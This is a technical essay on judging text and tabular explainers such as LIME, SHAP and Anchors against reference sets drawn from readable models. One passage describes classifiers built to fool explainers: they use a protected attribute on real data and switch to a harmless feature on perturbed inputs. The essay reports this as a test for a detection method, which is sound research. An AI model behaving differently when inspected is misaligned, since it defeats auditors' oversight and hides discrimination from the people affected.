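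Measuring how much the output changes when a word is deleted still requires a choice between weights and contributions, because the result depends on whether the unit is a distinct word or a single occurrence. Deleting all eight occurrences of "the" lowers the sum by 2.4, which is the word's contribution, while deleting one occurrence lowers it by 0.3, which is the word's weight.

Which words count as important also depends on which output the researcher measures. Deleting "plot" raises the sum by 2.1, and deleting "excellent" lowers it by 2.0. But a probability of 0.77 has more room to fall than to rise, so deleting "excellent" changes the probability more than twice as much. Ranking words by change in probability gives a third answer, with "the" and "excellent" as the top two.

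Deletion also compares the review with one that doesn't contain "the", and hardly any such reviews exist. The average review might be a fairer comparison. Suppose it contains "the" seven times, "plot" once, and the other three words so rarely that their averages round to zero. Measured from that average, "the" contributes only $0.3 \times (8 - 7) = 0.3$ and "plot" contributes −1.4. This puts the five words in the same order as ranking them by weight. For a linear model, a word's interventional Shapley value is its contribution measured from the average.

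Much of this disagreement disappears if the model records only whether a word occurs. Every word in the text then has a value of 1, so its contribution equals its weight, and deleting it changes the sum by that weight. The disagreement returns when the model uses word counts and is worst for tables of numbers such as incomes and ages, which most published comparisons use.

### The case for weights and the case for contributions

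A weight shows how much the output would change if the feature rose by one unit, which is useful to someone who wants to change the outcome. Adding another "excellent" to the review raises the sum by 2.0, while adding another "the" raises it by 0.3. But weights depend on the units used. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, the weight on income becomes 1,000 times as large, although every prediction stays the same. Income could then move from the bottom to the top of a list ranked by weight.

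Contributions don't have this problem, because the value shrinks as the weight grows. They also show how the model arrived at a particular output, and they add up to that output. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues defend contributions on those grounds in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021). They work with the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, which for a logistic regression is the model's weighted sum. They acknowledge that infinitely many sets of numbers add up to the same total, but argue that weight times value is the only decomposition the model uses.

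The argument is weaker than it looks because a feature's contribution depends on where its scale puts zero. Switching a model's temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit, with a new weight and constant to match, leaves its predictions unchanged but moves part of the temperature's contribution into the constant. Word counts have a natural zero, the absence of the word, so this objection matters less for text than for tabular data.

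Even with a natural zero, a missing feature can never receive credit. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the AND function, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and both weights were 0.422. When the first feature is present and the second is absent, the first contributes 0.422 and the second contributes 0. The AND is 0, however, only because the second feature is missing. Similarly, a review might get a low score because it lacks the word "excellent", but contributions measured from zero would not show this.

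Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that three commonly required properties fully determine the scores for a linear model. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline, a feature that never affects the output must score zero, and a feature's score for the sum of two models must be the sum of its scores for each. Each score must then be the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. This supports defining important words by their contributions rather than their weights, but it leaves the choice of baseline open, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the properties too restrictive.

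### A model that needs only one of two words

Suppose a model calls a review favourable if it contains "excellent" or "superb", and it is applied to a review that contains both. Several readable models make the same decisions. One is a logistic regression with a constant of −5 and a weight of 10 for each word. Another is a decision tree that tests for "excellent" first, and for "superb" only if "excellent" is missing. A third is a tree that tests the words in the opposite order.

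Suppose a model outputs 1 (favourable) if a text contains either of two words, and 0 (unfavourable) otherwise. If a text contains both words, deleting one leaves the output at 1, so neither word matters by the deletion standard. Shapley values average each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. The first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word has a value of one half.

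| Definition | "excellent" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the logistic regression | 10 | 10 |
| Path of the tree that tests "excellent" first | on the path | not on the path |
| Path of the tree that tests "superb" first | not on the path | on the path |
| Change in the decision when the word is deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the decision | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An explainer that returns both words has precision and recall of 1 if the reference set comes from the weights or the Shapley values. If the set comes from either tree path, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. The deletion standard gives an empty reference set, so precision is 0 and recall is undefined.

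The path records the computation the tree carried out, which is a reason to use it as the reference. Someone debugging the tree needs to know that it never tested for "superb" in this review. But many explainers use only the model's outputs, and the two trees have the same output for every possible text, so these explainers cannot distinguish them. If such an explainer returns the same word for both trees, that word is correct for at most one of them, and the explainer's average precision at $k = 1$ cannot exceed one half. This limit comes from the choice of reference, so improving the explainer would not remove it.

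A path can also include words that made no difference to the class. If a tree tests for "plot" and both branches lead to the same class, "plot" is still on the path of every text that reaches that test.

Deleting one word at a time has the opposite fault, since it misses words that can substitute for each other. But it needs no access to the parameters and applies to any model. Deleting groups of words solves the problem in this example, because removing both words changes the decision. However, the number of groups doubles with every extra word, and the result depends on which definition of importance is used. The smallest group whose deletion changes the decision contains both words, while the smallest group that is enough to keep the decision contains either one, so the second definition gives two equally correct answers.

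Shapley values avoid an empty reference set and treat interchangeable words alike. However, they combine the model's outputs for many incomplete texts, which may be unlike anything in its training data. They also don't distinguish a model that requires both "excellent" and "superb" from one that needs only one of them. Each word has a value of one half in both cases, although deleting a single word reverses the decision only when the model requires both.

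### The local linear map of a network

Some neural networks have something close to readable weights for each input. Many are built from units called ReLUs, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as none of them switches, a network made only of such units and weighted sums is exactly linear:

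$$f(x) = a_1x_1 + \dots + a_dx_d + b.$$

The coefficients $a_i$ are the gradient at that input. They are an attractive reference because they come from the network itself and are exact for all inputs that activate the same units.

But the choice between $a_i$ and $a_ix_i$ is the same choice between weights and contributions, and the constant $b$ belongs to no feature. In the "excellent" or "superb" model, $b$ can account for the entire output. Let $e$ and $s$ be 1 when the corresponding word is present and 0 when it is absent. A network with a single ReLU can compute the decision as $1 - \max(0, 1 - e - s)$. When both words are present, the unit is off and the network is locally the constant 1. Both coefficients are zero, so the map assigns no credit to either word, even though the output would be 0 if both were absent.

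Text adds another difficulty, because the inputs to such a network are embeddings, and a small change to an embedding usually doesn't correspond to any other word. Modern language models also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, so the map only approximates them.

### The definition decides which explainer wins

Published comparisons have used several of these definitions, and the best-scoring method varies with the definition. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explainers on tabular data, took the coefficients of a logistic regression as the truth. It scored each explainer by the share of its top features that were also among the features with the largest coefficients. On 1,000 applications for home-equity credit, the plain gradient and integrated gradients both scored 1.000, and LIME scored 0.910. Gradient times input scored 0.205 and SHAP 0.195,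 not far above the 0.149 of a random ranking.

The perfect scores follow from algebra. For a logistic regression with output probability $p$, the gradient with respect to feature $i$ is $p(1-p)w_i$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every feature, so the gradient ranks the features in the same order as the weights. Integrated gradients normally also multiplies by each feature's distance from the baseline, so its scores depend on the feature values. Agarwal and colleagues switched off that multiplication, which made the scores proportional to the weights again. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients would have ranked the features in the same order as gradient times input and also scored 0.205.

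SHAP did badly for the same reason. It estimates contributions measured from a baseline, so a benchmark based on weights marks it down even when its estimates are correct. Agarwal and colleagues present the results as an example of how the benchmark can reveal the limitations of explainers. On logistic regression, though, the low scores mostly show that two definitions of importance disagree. (The paper describes these scores as covering every possible list length, but a random ranking of 23 features would then average about 0.52. A random score of 0.149 fits an average over lists of one to six features.)

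The benchmark also includes a test that needs no reference, which adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the prediction changes. The gradient and LIME again scored higher, at 0.076, compared with 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for a random ranking. However, the test favours explainers that rank by weight, because when every feature receives noise of the same typical size, a linear model's sum changes in proportion to the weights. These scores therefore don't independently confirm the earlier result.

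#### Contributions on 20 datasets

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used contributions as the ground truth instead. They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows of the table and averages the change in output. The models were logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log odds also split into one term per feature. Each naive Bayes term measures how much more likely the feature's value is in one class than in the other.

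Over 20 datasets, the average rank correlation with the true contributions for logistic regression was 0.55 for permutation importance, 0.50 for LIME and 0.40 for SHAP. For naive Bayes, the figures were 0.63, 0.55 and 0.40. Across individual datasets, SHAP's correlation for logistic regression ranged from −0.30 to 0.90. On Spambase, where most features are word frequencies in emails, LIME had a correlation of 0.61 for logistic regression and −0.26 for naive Bayes.

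Rescaling the data changed which explainer scored best. The figures above are for standardised data, in which each numerical feature has an average of zero. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1, the correlations for logistic regression fell to 0.15 for LIME and 0.17 for permutation importance, while SHAP's stayed at 0.40 and became the highest. The accuracy of the models hardly changed. The researchers tentatively suggest that explainers may make hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. But moving each feature's zero point also changes the contributions themselves, so the explainers were compared with different correct values.

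The absolute numbers are harder to trust. According to the formula in the paper, permutation importance for a linear model equals, apart from the sign, the weight times the distance between a feature's value and its average. On standardised numerical features that is the size of the true contribution, so the rank correlation should be 1. On Banknote, which has only numerical features, it was 0.78, so something in the set-up must differ from the formula. The study is good evidence that the results depend on the data, the model and the scaling, but weak evidence that any of the three explainers is the most accurate.

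#### Whom to blame for a low score

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, objects that the coefficients in OpenXAI are the same for every input, so they describe the model as a whole, while explainers such as LIME are supposed to describe one prediction. The blame problem is that a low score may be caused by the explainer or the model, and most evaluations cannot show which.

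Some references are taken from the recipe used to generate artificial data, which may not match what the trained model uses. Agarwal and colleagues warned that if features A and B determine the label but correlate with C and D, an accurate model may rely on C and D. An explainer that correctly reported this would then lose points. To avoid the problem, they generated artificial data with independent features in well-separated clusters, and proved that the most accurate possible model must use the intended features. But the proof doesn't cover less accurate models, and the models they trained on these data had accuracies of 82% and 90%. Akhavan Rahnama also points to a cluster where the recipe treats a feature as irrelevant although the trained model's nearest decision boundary depends on it.

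According to Akhavan Rahnama, only references taken from readable models avoid the blame problem, because they come from the same model that the explainer is explaining. A low score then can't be blamed on the model, but it can still result from how importance is defined. Akhavan Rahnama trained one logistic regression on 1,000 artificial points and plotted the importance of its two features at each point under several definitions. Importance defined by the coefficients was the same at every point, while importance defined by the contributions varied. When importance was measured by replacing a feature with its average, the second feature had none at most points, though both the data and the decision boundary depended on it.

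#### Adding up the effects

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, extended contributions to models that sum arbitrary functions, each of one or more features. They object to gradients as a reference because a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. Suppose a model adds $4n - n^2$ for $n$ occurrences of "excellent". With three occurrences, the contribution is +3 but the slope is −2, so another "excellent" would lower the sum.

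If several features share one function, the framework adds up the explainer's scores for them and compares the total with the function's output. For the "excellent" or "superb" model, an explainer could give each word one half or give one word everything, and both would count as correct. This avoids deciding how to split the credit. But if every feature in a network interacted with every other, any scores with the right total would pass. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a separate measure of how closely the explainer's groups of features match the model's.

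They also convert the explainers' outputs to a common definition before comparing them. They multiply LIME's coefficients by the feature values. SHAP measures from the average, so they add the average true contribution back to its scores. SHAP then had by far the lowest error, on a scale where 0 means that the scores point in exactly the right direction and 1 that they are at right angles to it. On home-equity credit data like those in OpenXAI, the error for an additive model made of smooth curves was 0.003 with SHAP and 0.949 with LIME. For a sparse neural network, the errors were 0.001 and 0.193.

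This nearly reverses OpenXAI's result, although the models were different. SHAP's success again follows mostly from algebra. When a model is a sum of functions that share no features, the interventional Shapley values for each function's features add up to that function's contribution minus its average. Adding the average back restores the true contribution, apart from sampling error. This conversion is reasonable, but it calculates the average from the model's true contributions, which nobody would know for a network that isn't readable.

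#### Importance as the effect of an intervention

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in the model's output when they alter that feature alone. This definition applies even to networks whose inner workings nobody can interpret, and because it is based directly on the model's behaviour, it remains valid when the model makes mistakes. To keep the altered inputs realistic, they built artificial datasets that already include such alterations. In the images, the features are parts of a bird, such as its wings, and the training set includes birds with parts missing.

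One study of tabular data divided each feature's range into 100 steps and defined importance as the change in the model's output when the feature moves down by one step. Its neural network was trained on about four million examples with three features each. The gradient scored 0.980 out of 1 for similarity to the true importances, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients, 0.601 for Kernel SHAP and 0.560 for LIME.

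The effect of changing a feature by one hundredth of the range is nearly a measurement of slope, which is what the gradient computes, so the gradient had a large advantage. LIME and Kernel SHAP instead replaced features with zero, which is usually a much larger change. On bird images, where the intervention removes a whole part, the gradient's similarity was only 0.378. On a second measure, which tests whether a method separates relevant from irrelevant areas, the gradient scored 0.500, which is chance level, and LIME scored highest at 0.932. On time series, the best method was RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, and Kernel SHAP's similarity was almost zero.

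Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude from this that no explainer is best for every kind of data. They may be right, but their interventions also changed with the kind of data, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the definition of importance. The interventions also alter only one part at a time, so two parts that can replace each other would both count as unimportant.

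### Every definition is also an explainer

These results have a common cause, which is that each definition of importance matches an explanation method. On a linear model, the gradient ranks features by weight, and gradient times input ranks them by contribution. Deleting one feature at a time is itself an explanation method, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. A researcher who chooses one of these definitions as the truth therefore also chooses which explainer will come closest to it. It is circular to then present the score as evidence that the explainer is better.

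Using simpler models doesn't remove the problem. Taimeskhanov and Garreau build explanations from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, which are about as simple as a model can be. Even with these functions, someone has to decide how much credit each feature gets for the input being inside the box. Different decisions lead to different existing explainers for the complete model.

The choice of definition is less arbitrary once the researcher knows what question the explanation should answer. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused needs contributions, measured from a sensible comparison such as a typical successful applicant. One who asks what to change needs something closer to weights. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier would still work without a certain word needs deletion. A researcher can choose the definition that suits the question before running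 the test, and convert each explainer's scores to that definition where possible, as Carmichael and Scheirer did. Any remaining mismatch is then more likely to be the explainer's error.

Reporting scores under more than one definition also helps. If an explainer misses a word that has a large weight, a large contribution and a large effect when deleted, the choice of definition doesn't explain the error. Most of the definitions agree for a sparse linear model that records only whether each word is present, which makes such models useful tests despite their simplicity.

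### Scoring explanations without a reference set

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) prefer to score explanations without a reference. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways. Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for scoring explanations. The preferred explanation should be able to change with the input, should change with the model, and should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

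They argue that fixed coefficients violate the principle about inputs, because the same explanation is then best for every input. They also find that ranking scores are insensitive to the model. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 put the features in the same order as weights of 0.5 and 0.3, so any explanation gets the same score for both models. Tests that alter the input violate the principle about unrealistic inputs. These tests are also circular, because the alteration can be chosen so that the test reproduces SHAP or LIME exactly.

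The objection about inputs is sound, but it applies only to coefficients, since contributions change with the input. The objection about the two models seems mistaken when the goal is a list of top words, because the same list is correct for any two models that rank their features in the same order.

Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's output. For each input, it reduces the dataset to the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest. It then finds the other inputs most similar on those features and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original input. The score is the share of correct predictions over the whole dataset. AXE never creates artificial inputs and needs no access to the model's parameters.

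It also works well for the "excellent" or "superb" model. The model classifies every review that contains either word as positive, so an explanation that names either one leads to the correct guess, whereas deletion assigns no importance to either word.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models designed to deceive explainers. On real data, these models base their decisions entirely on a protected attribute, such as race or gender. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, they switch to a harmless feature, so that the explainer reports that feature. For all ten models, AXE gave its highest score to the explanation that named the protected attribute. In one case the score was 1.00, against 0.68 for the explanation that named the harmless feature. Two tests that alter the input failed for three and seven of the ten models.

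AXE can reward an explanation for naming a feature that predicts the model's output but that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model classifies a review as favourable exactly when it contains "superb", which 500 of 1,000 reviews do. "Moving" occurs in 475 of those 500 reviews and in 25 of the others. With $n = 1$, an explanation that always names "superb" scores 1.00, and one that always names "moving" scores about 0.95. Yet deleting "moving" would never change the classification, and the second explanation has a precision of zero against the model's reference set. The observational Shapley value has the same weakness, because it credits features for their correlation with the features the model uses.

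AXE also falls short of the principle that explanations should depend on the model. The principle was meant to distinguish models that reach the same predictions in different ways, but AXE uses only a model's predictions. If two models make the same predictions on a dataset, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, even if one model relies on "superb" and the other on a word that always appears alongside it.

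The test with deceptive models could not reveal this weakness, because a single attribute determined the output and no other feature predicted it nearly as well. The test also required Rawal and colleagues to know in advance which attribute each model used, since they could not otherwise have told that AXE had succeeded.

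## Theory of which words explainers recover from simple models

For a few kinds of simple classifier, mathematicians can prove which words an explainer will return without running it. These proofs show what score to expect on a readable model and which parts of a low score come from the explainer's settings.

### What LIME's scores converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out LIME's scores for a text with $d$ distinct words. To make a copy of the text, LIME draws a number from 1 to $d$, each equally likely, and deletes that many words at random, along with all their repetitions. If $t$ is the share of words deleted, the copy gets the weight

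$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ controls how fast a copy's weight falls as more words are removed. At the default of 0.25, a copy that keeps half the words has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a quarter has a weight of 0.14. LIME fits a linear regression with these weights, and its coefficients are the scores.

The scores vary between runs because the copies are random. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, for any model with a bounded output, the scores settle at fixed values as the number of copies grows. They give an exact formula for those values, which becomes simple when the text has many words and all copies count equally (an infinite bandwidth):

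$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{word } k \text{ kept}]\right).$$

A word scores highly if the model's output $f$ is higher, on average, on copies that keep it than on copies that keep a typical word. Suppose the output is 1 when "superb" occurs and 0 otherwise. The output averages 1 over copies that keep "superb" and about 2/3 over copies that keep some other word, because a copy that keeps one word has probably kept most of the others. This difference of 1/3 corresponds to a score of 1 for "superb", while every other word scores about 0.

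The formula is also additive, meaning LIME's scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. We can therefore split a complicated model into simple pieces and explain them separately.

The analysis follows LIME's default implementation with two exceptions. It leaves out the step that selects a limited number of words, so every word gets a score. It also ignores a small penalty on large coefficients, which hardly matters when there are thousands of copies and a few dozen words.

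### Trees that test for words

A decision tree that tests whether words occur is a sum of simpler models, each of which outputs 1 only if certain words are all present. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply that if such a condition needs $p$ words and all copies count equally, each of those words scores higher than any other word by exactly

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}.$$

The gap is 1 for a single word, 1/2 for a pair and 3/10 for three words.

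One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". If $F$, $A$ and $E$ are 1 when the respective words are present and 0 otherwise, the output is $F + AE - FAE$. In a review that contains all three words, "food" therefore scores $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$, and the other two score $1/2 - 3/10 = 0.2$ each. With the default bandwidth and a 35-word review, the formulas give about 0.56 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the others, so the bandwidth changes the scores but not their order. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a review of that length, with 5,000 copies per run, and the scores closely matched their predictions.

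If the reference set is every word in the tree's rule that occurs in the review, LIME's precision and recall are both 1 at $k = 3$. If the reference set is instead the path of a tree that tests for "food" first, only "food" is correct, and precision at $k = 3$ is 1/3. LIME also can't return a word that the tree tested for but that isn't in the review, because LIME only deletes words from the text.

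Words outside the rule score close to zero, though not always exactly zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proved that tabular LIME gives unused features a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for text, and their formulas show that it is false. For a condition that needs two words, with equal weights, every unused word gets a score of $-1/(d(d-1))$, or about −0.001 in a 30-word text. This happens because the tabular version changes each feature independently, whereas in text an unused word is more likely to be present in copies that kept more words, and those copies are also more likely to contain the two important ones. The effect is far too small to change the top of a ranking, but it means that a nonzero score from LIME isn't evidence that the model used the word.

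### Linear models

If a model adds up a fixed contribution from each word present, LIME's scores converge to those contributions at any bandwidth. This follows from the single-word result and additivity. It also holds for word counts, because LIME deletes all repetitions of a word together, so LIME recovers each word's contribution rather than its weight.

Many text classifiers use TF-IDF values instead of counts. These multiply a word's count by a factor that is larger for rarer words, then rescale the whole list of values to length 1. The rescaling complicates matters, since deleting some words raises the values of the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau find that word $j$, with weight $\lambda_j$ and TF-IDF value $\phi_j$, gets a score of about

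$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\phi_j.$$

The factor 1.36 is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking by contribution. This result needs more assumptions than the one for trees. The copies must have equal weight, the text must have many distinct words, and no word may account for much of the TF-IDF total. In experiments, the approximation worked well at the default bandwidth of 0.25, but at 0.05 it overestimated the size of the scores.

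A logistic regression adds up its words' contributions and then converts the sum into a probability, which is the output LIME explains. The conversion is not linear, but if the model uses word presence or counts, LIME's scores still put the words in the same signed order as their contributions. The difference between two words' scores depends only on copies of the text that keep one word and not the other. Each copy that keeps only the first word has an otherwise identical copy that keeps only the second, and the two are equally likely and equally weighted. If the first word has the larger contribution, its copy has the larger sum and therefore the higher probability, so the first word gets the higher score. The order by absolute size is less reliable, because the probability curve is flatter at its ends and can shrink a positive contribution more than a negative one, or the reverse.

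### What a limited number of copies adds

Mardaoui and Garreau also prove how many copies are enough to bring the scores close to their limits, but the number is impractically large. For a 30-word text at the default bandwidth, it is more than $10^{90}$, whereas the software makes 5,000. They suspect the bound is much higher than necessary, since their predictions were just as accurate for a 52-word review as for a 29-word one. With only 50 copies, however, the scores varied greatly.

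Noise in LIME's scores comes from the part of the model's output that a linear formula can't reproduce. If the output is exactly linear in the presence of words, the regression fits every copy perfectly, and LIME recovers the contributions from almost any sufficiently varied set of copies. For a condition that needs two words, a rough calculation with 5,000 copies gives each score a standard error of about 0.01, far below the gap of 0.5. For a condition that needs ten words, the gap shrinks to 0.045 while the noise stays about the same. A test on a linear model therefore understates how unstable LIME will be on a model with complicated rules.

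*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows how this noise can hide real differences. Patel kept a tabular classifier fixed, replaced exact ages with coarser values, and measured how much the score for age changed. In all six conditions, Kernel SHAP's score changed by more than it usually varied between runs, but LIME's did in only two. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs.

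### LIME and Anchors on the same classifiers

LIME's success on these models isn't automatic, as a comparison with Anchors shows. To find the smallest set of words that keeps the prediction the same, Anchors holds a candidate set fixed, replaces each other word in the text with a placeholder half the time, and accepts the set if the prediction stays the same in at least 95% of cases. (Its developers call this percentage "precision", which has nothing to do with precision against a reference set.)

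*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) analyses a version of Anchors that checks every possible set of words. It proves that this version passes the most basic test of an explainer, because it never selects a word the classifier ignores. For linear classifiers, this version of Anchors chooses words by their weight multiplied by the rarity factor from TF-IDF. LIME's score also includes how often the word occurs in the text, so the two methods can rank the words of the same linear model differently.

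LIME and Anchors differ even more on rule-based classifiers. Lopardo and Garreau applied both methods to a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". On a review containing all three words, LIME gave all of them substantial scores, with "good" the highest. Anchors returned only "good", because that word alone is enough to make the classifier output 1. Measured against a reference set of all three words, Anchors has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3.

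That low recall follows from the definition of Anchors, which isn't designed to list every word in the rule. Its handling of repeated words is harder to defend. Lopardo and Garreau used a classifier that requires both "very" and "good", and a review that repeats "very". When "very" appears four times, the explanation must include both words. When it appears five times, the explanation can omit "very", although the rule is the same. Anchors replaces each occurrence separately, so the chance that every "very" disappears is 1/16 with four occurrences and 1/32 with five. Only the second is below the permitted failure rate of 5%, so "good" alone is enough in that case. LIME deletes all the occurrences together, and its scores don't change with the number of occurrences.

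Lopardo and Garreau also ran LIME on the logistic models for which Anchors had average Jaccard similarities between 0.22 and 0.67. When LIME returned as many words per text as Anchors had, its average similarities were 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 on the three sets of reviews. Its average precision must therefore be between 0.94 and 0.98 on all three.

These scores are high partly because the reference uses contributions, which LIME recovers in theory. The scores also show little about partly correct lists. On the Yelp reviews, LIME's scores averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22, about the largest possible for that average, so nearly every list must have been entirely right or entirely wrong. A list that misses every reference word is most likely very short.

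### Why many methods agree on nearly linear models

The results so far concern particular explainers, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a result for every method with three properties that together determine the scores for a linear model. The properties are completeness (the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline), sensitivity (an unused feature scores zero) and linearity (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores).

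Suppose the model $f$ is smooth and its features lie between 0 and 1. Near the input, $f$ equals a constant, plus a linear function whose slopes are the gradient, plus a remainder caused by curvature. By linearity, a method can score the three parts separately. The constant gets a score of zero, and each feature in the linear part gets its slope times its distance from the baseline, as in any linear model. Therefore

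$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{error},$$

where $x$ is the input, $x'$ is the baseline and $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. With a baseline of zeros, the first term is gradient times input.

To bound the error, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add a fourth condition, that a small change in the model's outputs changes the scores by at most $L$ times as much. The error is then at most $L\,d\,M/2$, where $M$ is the model's greatest curvature over its input range. For a linear model, $M$ is zero and the methods agree exactly.

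Shapley values computed from a fixed baseline meet all four conditions because they are averages of differences between outputs. Integrated gradients meets only the first three, since a tiny ripple in the output can have a steep gradient, but a direct calculation shows that integrated gradients differs from gradient times input by at most $M\sqrt{d}/2$.

The general bound is loose for models that are not close to linear. Completeness alone implies that $L$ is at least $2/\sqrt{d}$, so the bound is at least $M\sqrt{d}$. For example, the function $x_1x_2$, which requires two words to be present, has curvature 1, so its error bound is at least 1.41. When both words are present, completeness requires their scores to add up to 1, so the bound is larger than the total being divided between them. In this case, gradient times input gives each word a score of 1, while integrated gradients gives each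 word 0.5.

The three properties are sufficient for this agreement but not necessary. On TF-IDF models, LIME's scores add up to 1.36 times the linear model's output, which violates completeness, but LIME still ranks the words in the same order as gradient times input.

### Recall and precision with a threshold

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also define recall and precision for a linear model, but without fixing the number of words returned. The reference set contains every feature whose weight $w_j$ is larger in absolute value than a threshold $\tau$. The explainer returns every feature whose score $\phi_j$ is at least $\alpha$ in absolute value. So

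$$R = \frac{\#\{j : |w_j| > \tau,\ |\phi_j| \ge \alpha\}}{\#\{j : |w_j| > \tau\}}, \qquad P = \frac{\#\{j : |w_j| > \tau,\ |\phi_j| \ge \alpha\}}{\#\{j : |\phi_j| \ge \alpha\}}.$$

Like any threshold, $\alpha$ makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. In the film-review example, the four nonzero weights were 2.1 for "superb", −1.4 for "dull", 0.9 for "moving" and −0.8 for "weak". Let $\tau$ be 0.5, so that all four words are in the reference set, and let $\alpha$ be 1. An explainer that recovers the weights perfectly returns only "superb" and "dull", so its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2. If it multiplied every score by 1.36, it would return all four words and its recall would be 1. If it halved every score, it would return only "superb" and its recall would be 1/4. All three versions would have the same precision and recall at any fixed $k$.

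With a threshold, an explainer can return four words for one text and nine for another, which avoids the ceilings that a fixed $k$ imposes.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau state a lemma that any explanation with the highest possible precision also has the highest possible recall. The lemma is false as stated, because the explanation in the film-review example has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2. Their proof covers only explanations in which every reference feature is above the threshold and every other feature is below it. These explanations maximise both scores, but precision is also 1 when the explainer returns a single reference feature and misses all the others. Tuning an explainer for precision alone could therefore produce very short lists.

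Tuning for recall alone is no better, because in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework an explainer can achieve perfect recall by giving every feature the same score, as long as that score is above the threshold. They acknowledge that trivial solutions exist and present their recall result as a sanity check.

### What a high score on a linear model is worth

In a sparse linear model that records only whether each word is present, the contribution of each word in the text equals its weight, so many explainers score words by their weights. These include the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley value measured from an empty text, the deletion of one word at a time, and LIME with enough perturbed copies of the text. All six have a precision and recall of 1 when they return as many words as the model used.

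A high score on such a model is therefore a minimum requirement for an explainer. A low score is more informative because it indicates a specific fault, such as a bug, too few copies, a poor selection step or a mismatch between the explainer's definition of importance and the reference set. Random rankings and explainers that just pick emotional words would also score low. But the test can't show which of the six methods would do best on a harder model, because they differ only when the model isn't linear.

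When these methods score differently on linear models, practical choices are the likely cause. This applies to the recall that Ribeiro and colleagues measured for LIME on sparse logistic regressions. Their version of LIME selected a limited number of words and explained a probability, so the experiment tested steps that Mardaoui and Garreau's theorems do not cover.

### Where the guarantees stop

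Interactions between words are the first difficulty. The table shows LIME's limiting scores for three models that use the words "excellent" and "superb", on a 30-word text containing both. The two words get equal scores, so each number is the score of either word.

| The model outputs 1 if the text contains | Copies count equally | Default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| both words | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| at least one of the words | 0.50 | 0.36 |
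| exactly one of the words | 0.00 | −0.29 |

When copies count equally, LIME can't distinguish the first two models, a weakness it shares with Shapley values. For the third model, it gives all 30 words the same tiny score, so any ranking comes from sampling noise and the expected precision is that of a random list, 2/30. The default bandwidth prevents this tie because it gives more weight to copies that keep both words.

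However, the default bandwidth can also miss important words. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two words occurs, 0.45 if both do, and 0 if neither does. At the default bandwidth, both words score almost exactly zero, although deleting either one would raise the output from 0.45 to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau also show a real review in which the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

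LIME deletes words without regard to which ones normally occur together, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the tabular version likewise ignores correlations in the training data. This helps LIME give a low score to a word that merely accompanies the one the model uses. But it also makes the scores depend on texts unlike any the model was trained on. If the model behaves differently on those texts, as Rawal and colleagues' deceptive models did, generating more of them only makes LIME converge more reliably on the wrong feature.

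The proof that LIME's scores converge also applies to deep networks, because it requires only that the model's output be bounded. But it doesn't show that the highest-scoring words are the ones the network used. The scores converge to an average over texts with words removed, and no one has a simple rule for the network's behavior to compare that average with. For Anchors on neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues have only experimental evidence, in which the method tended to choose words with large positive gradients, scaled by the words' rarity.

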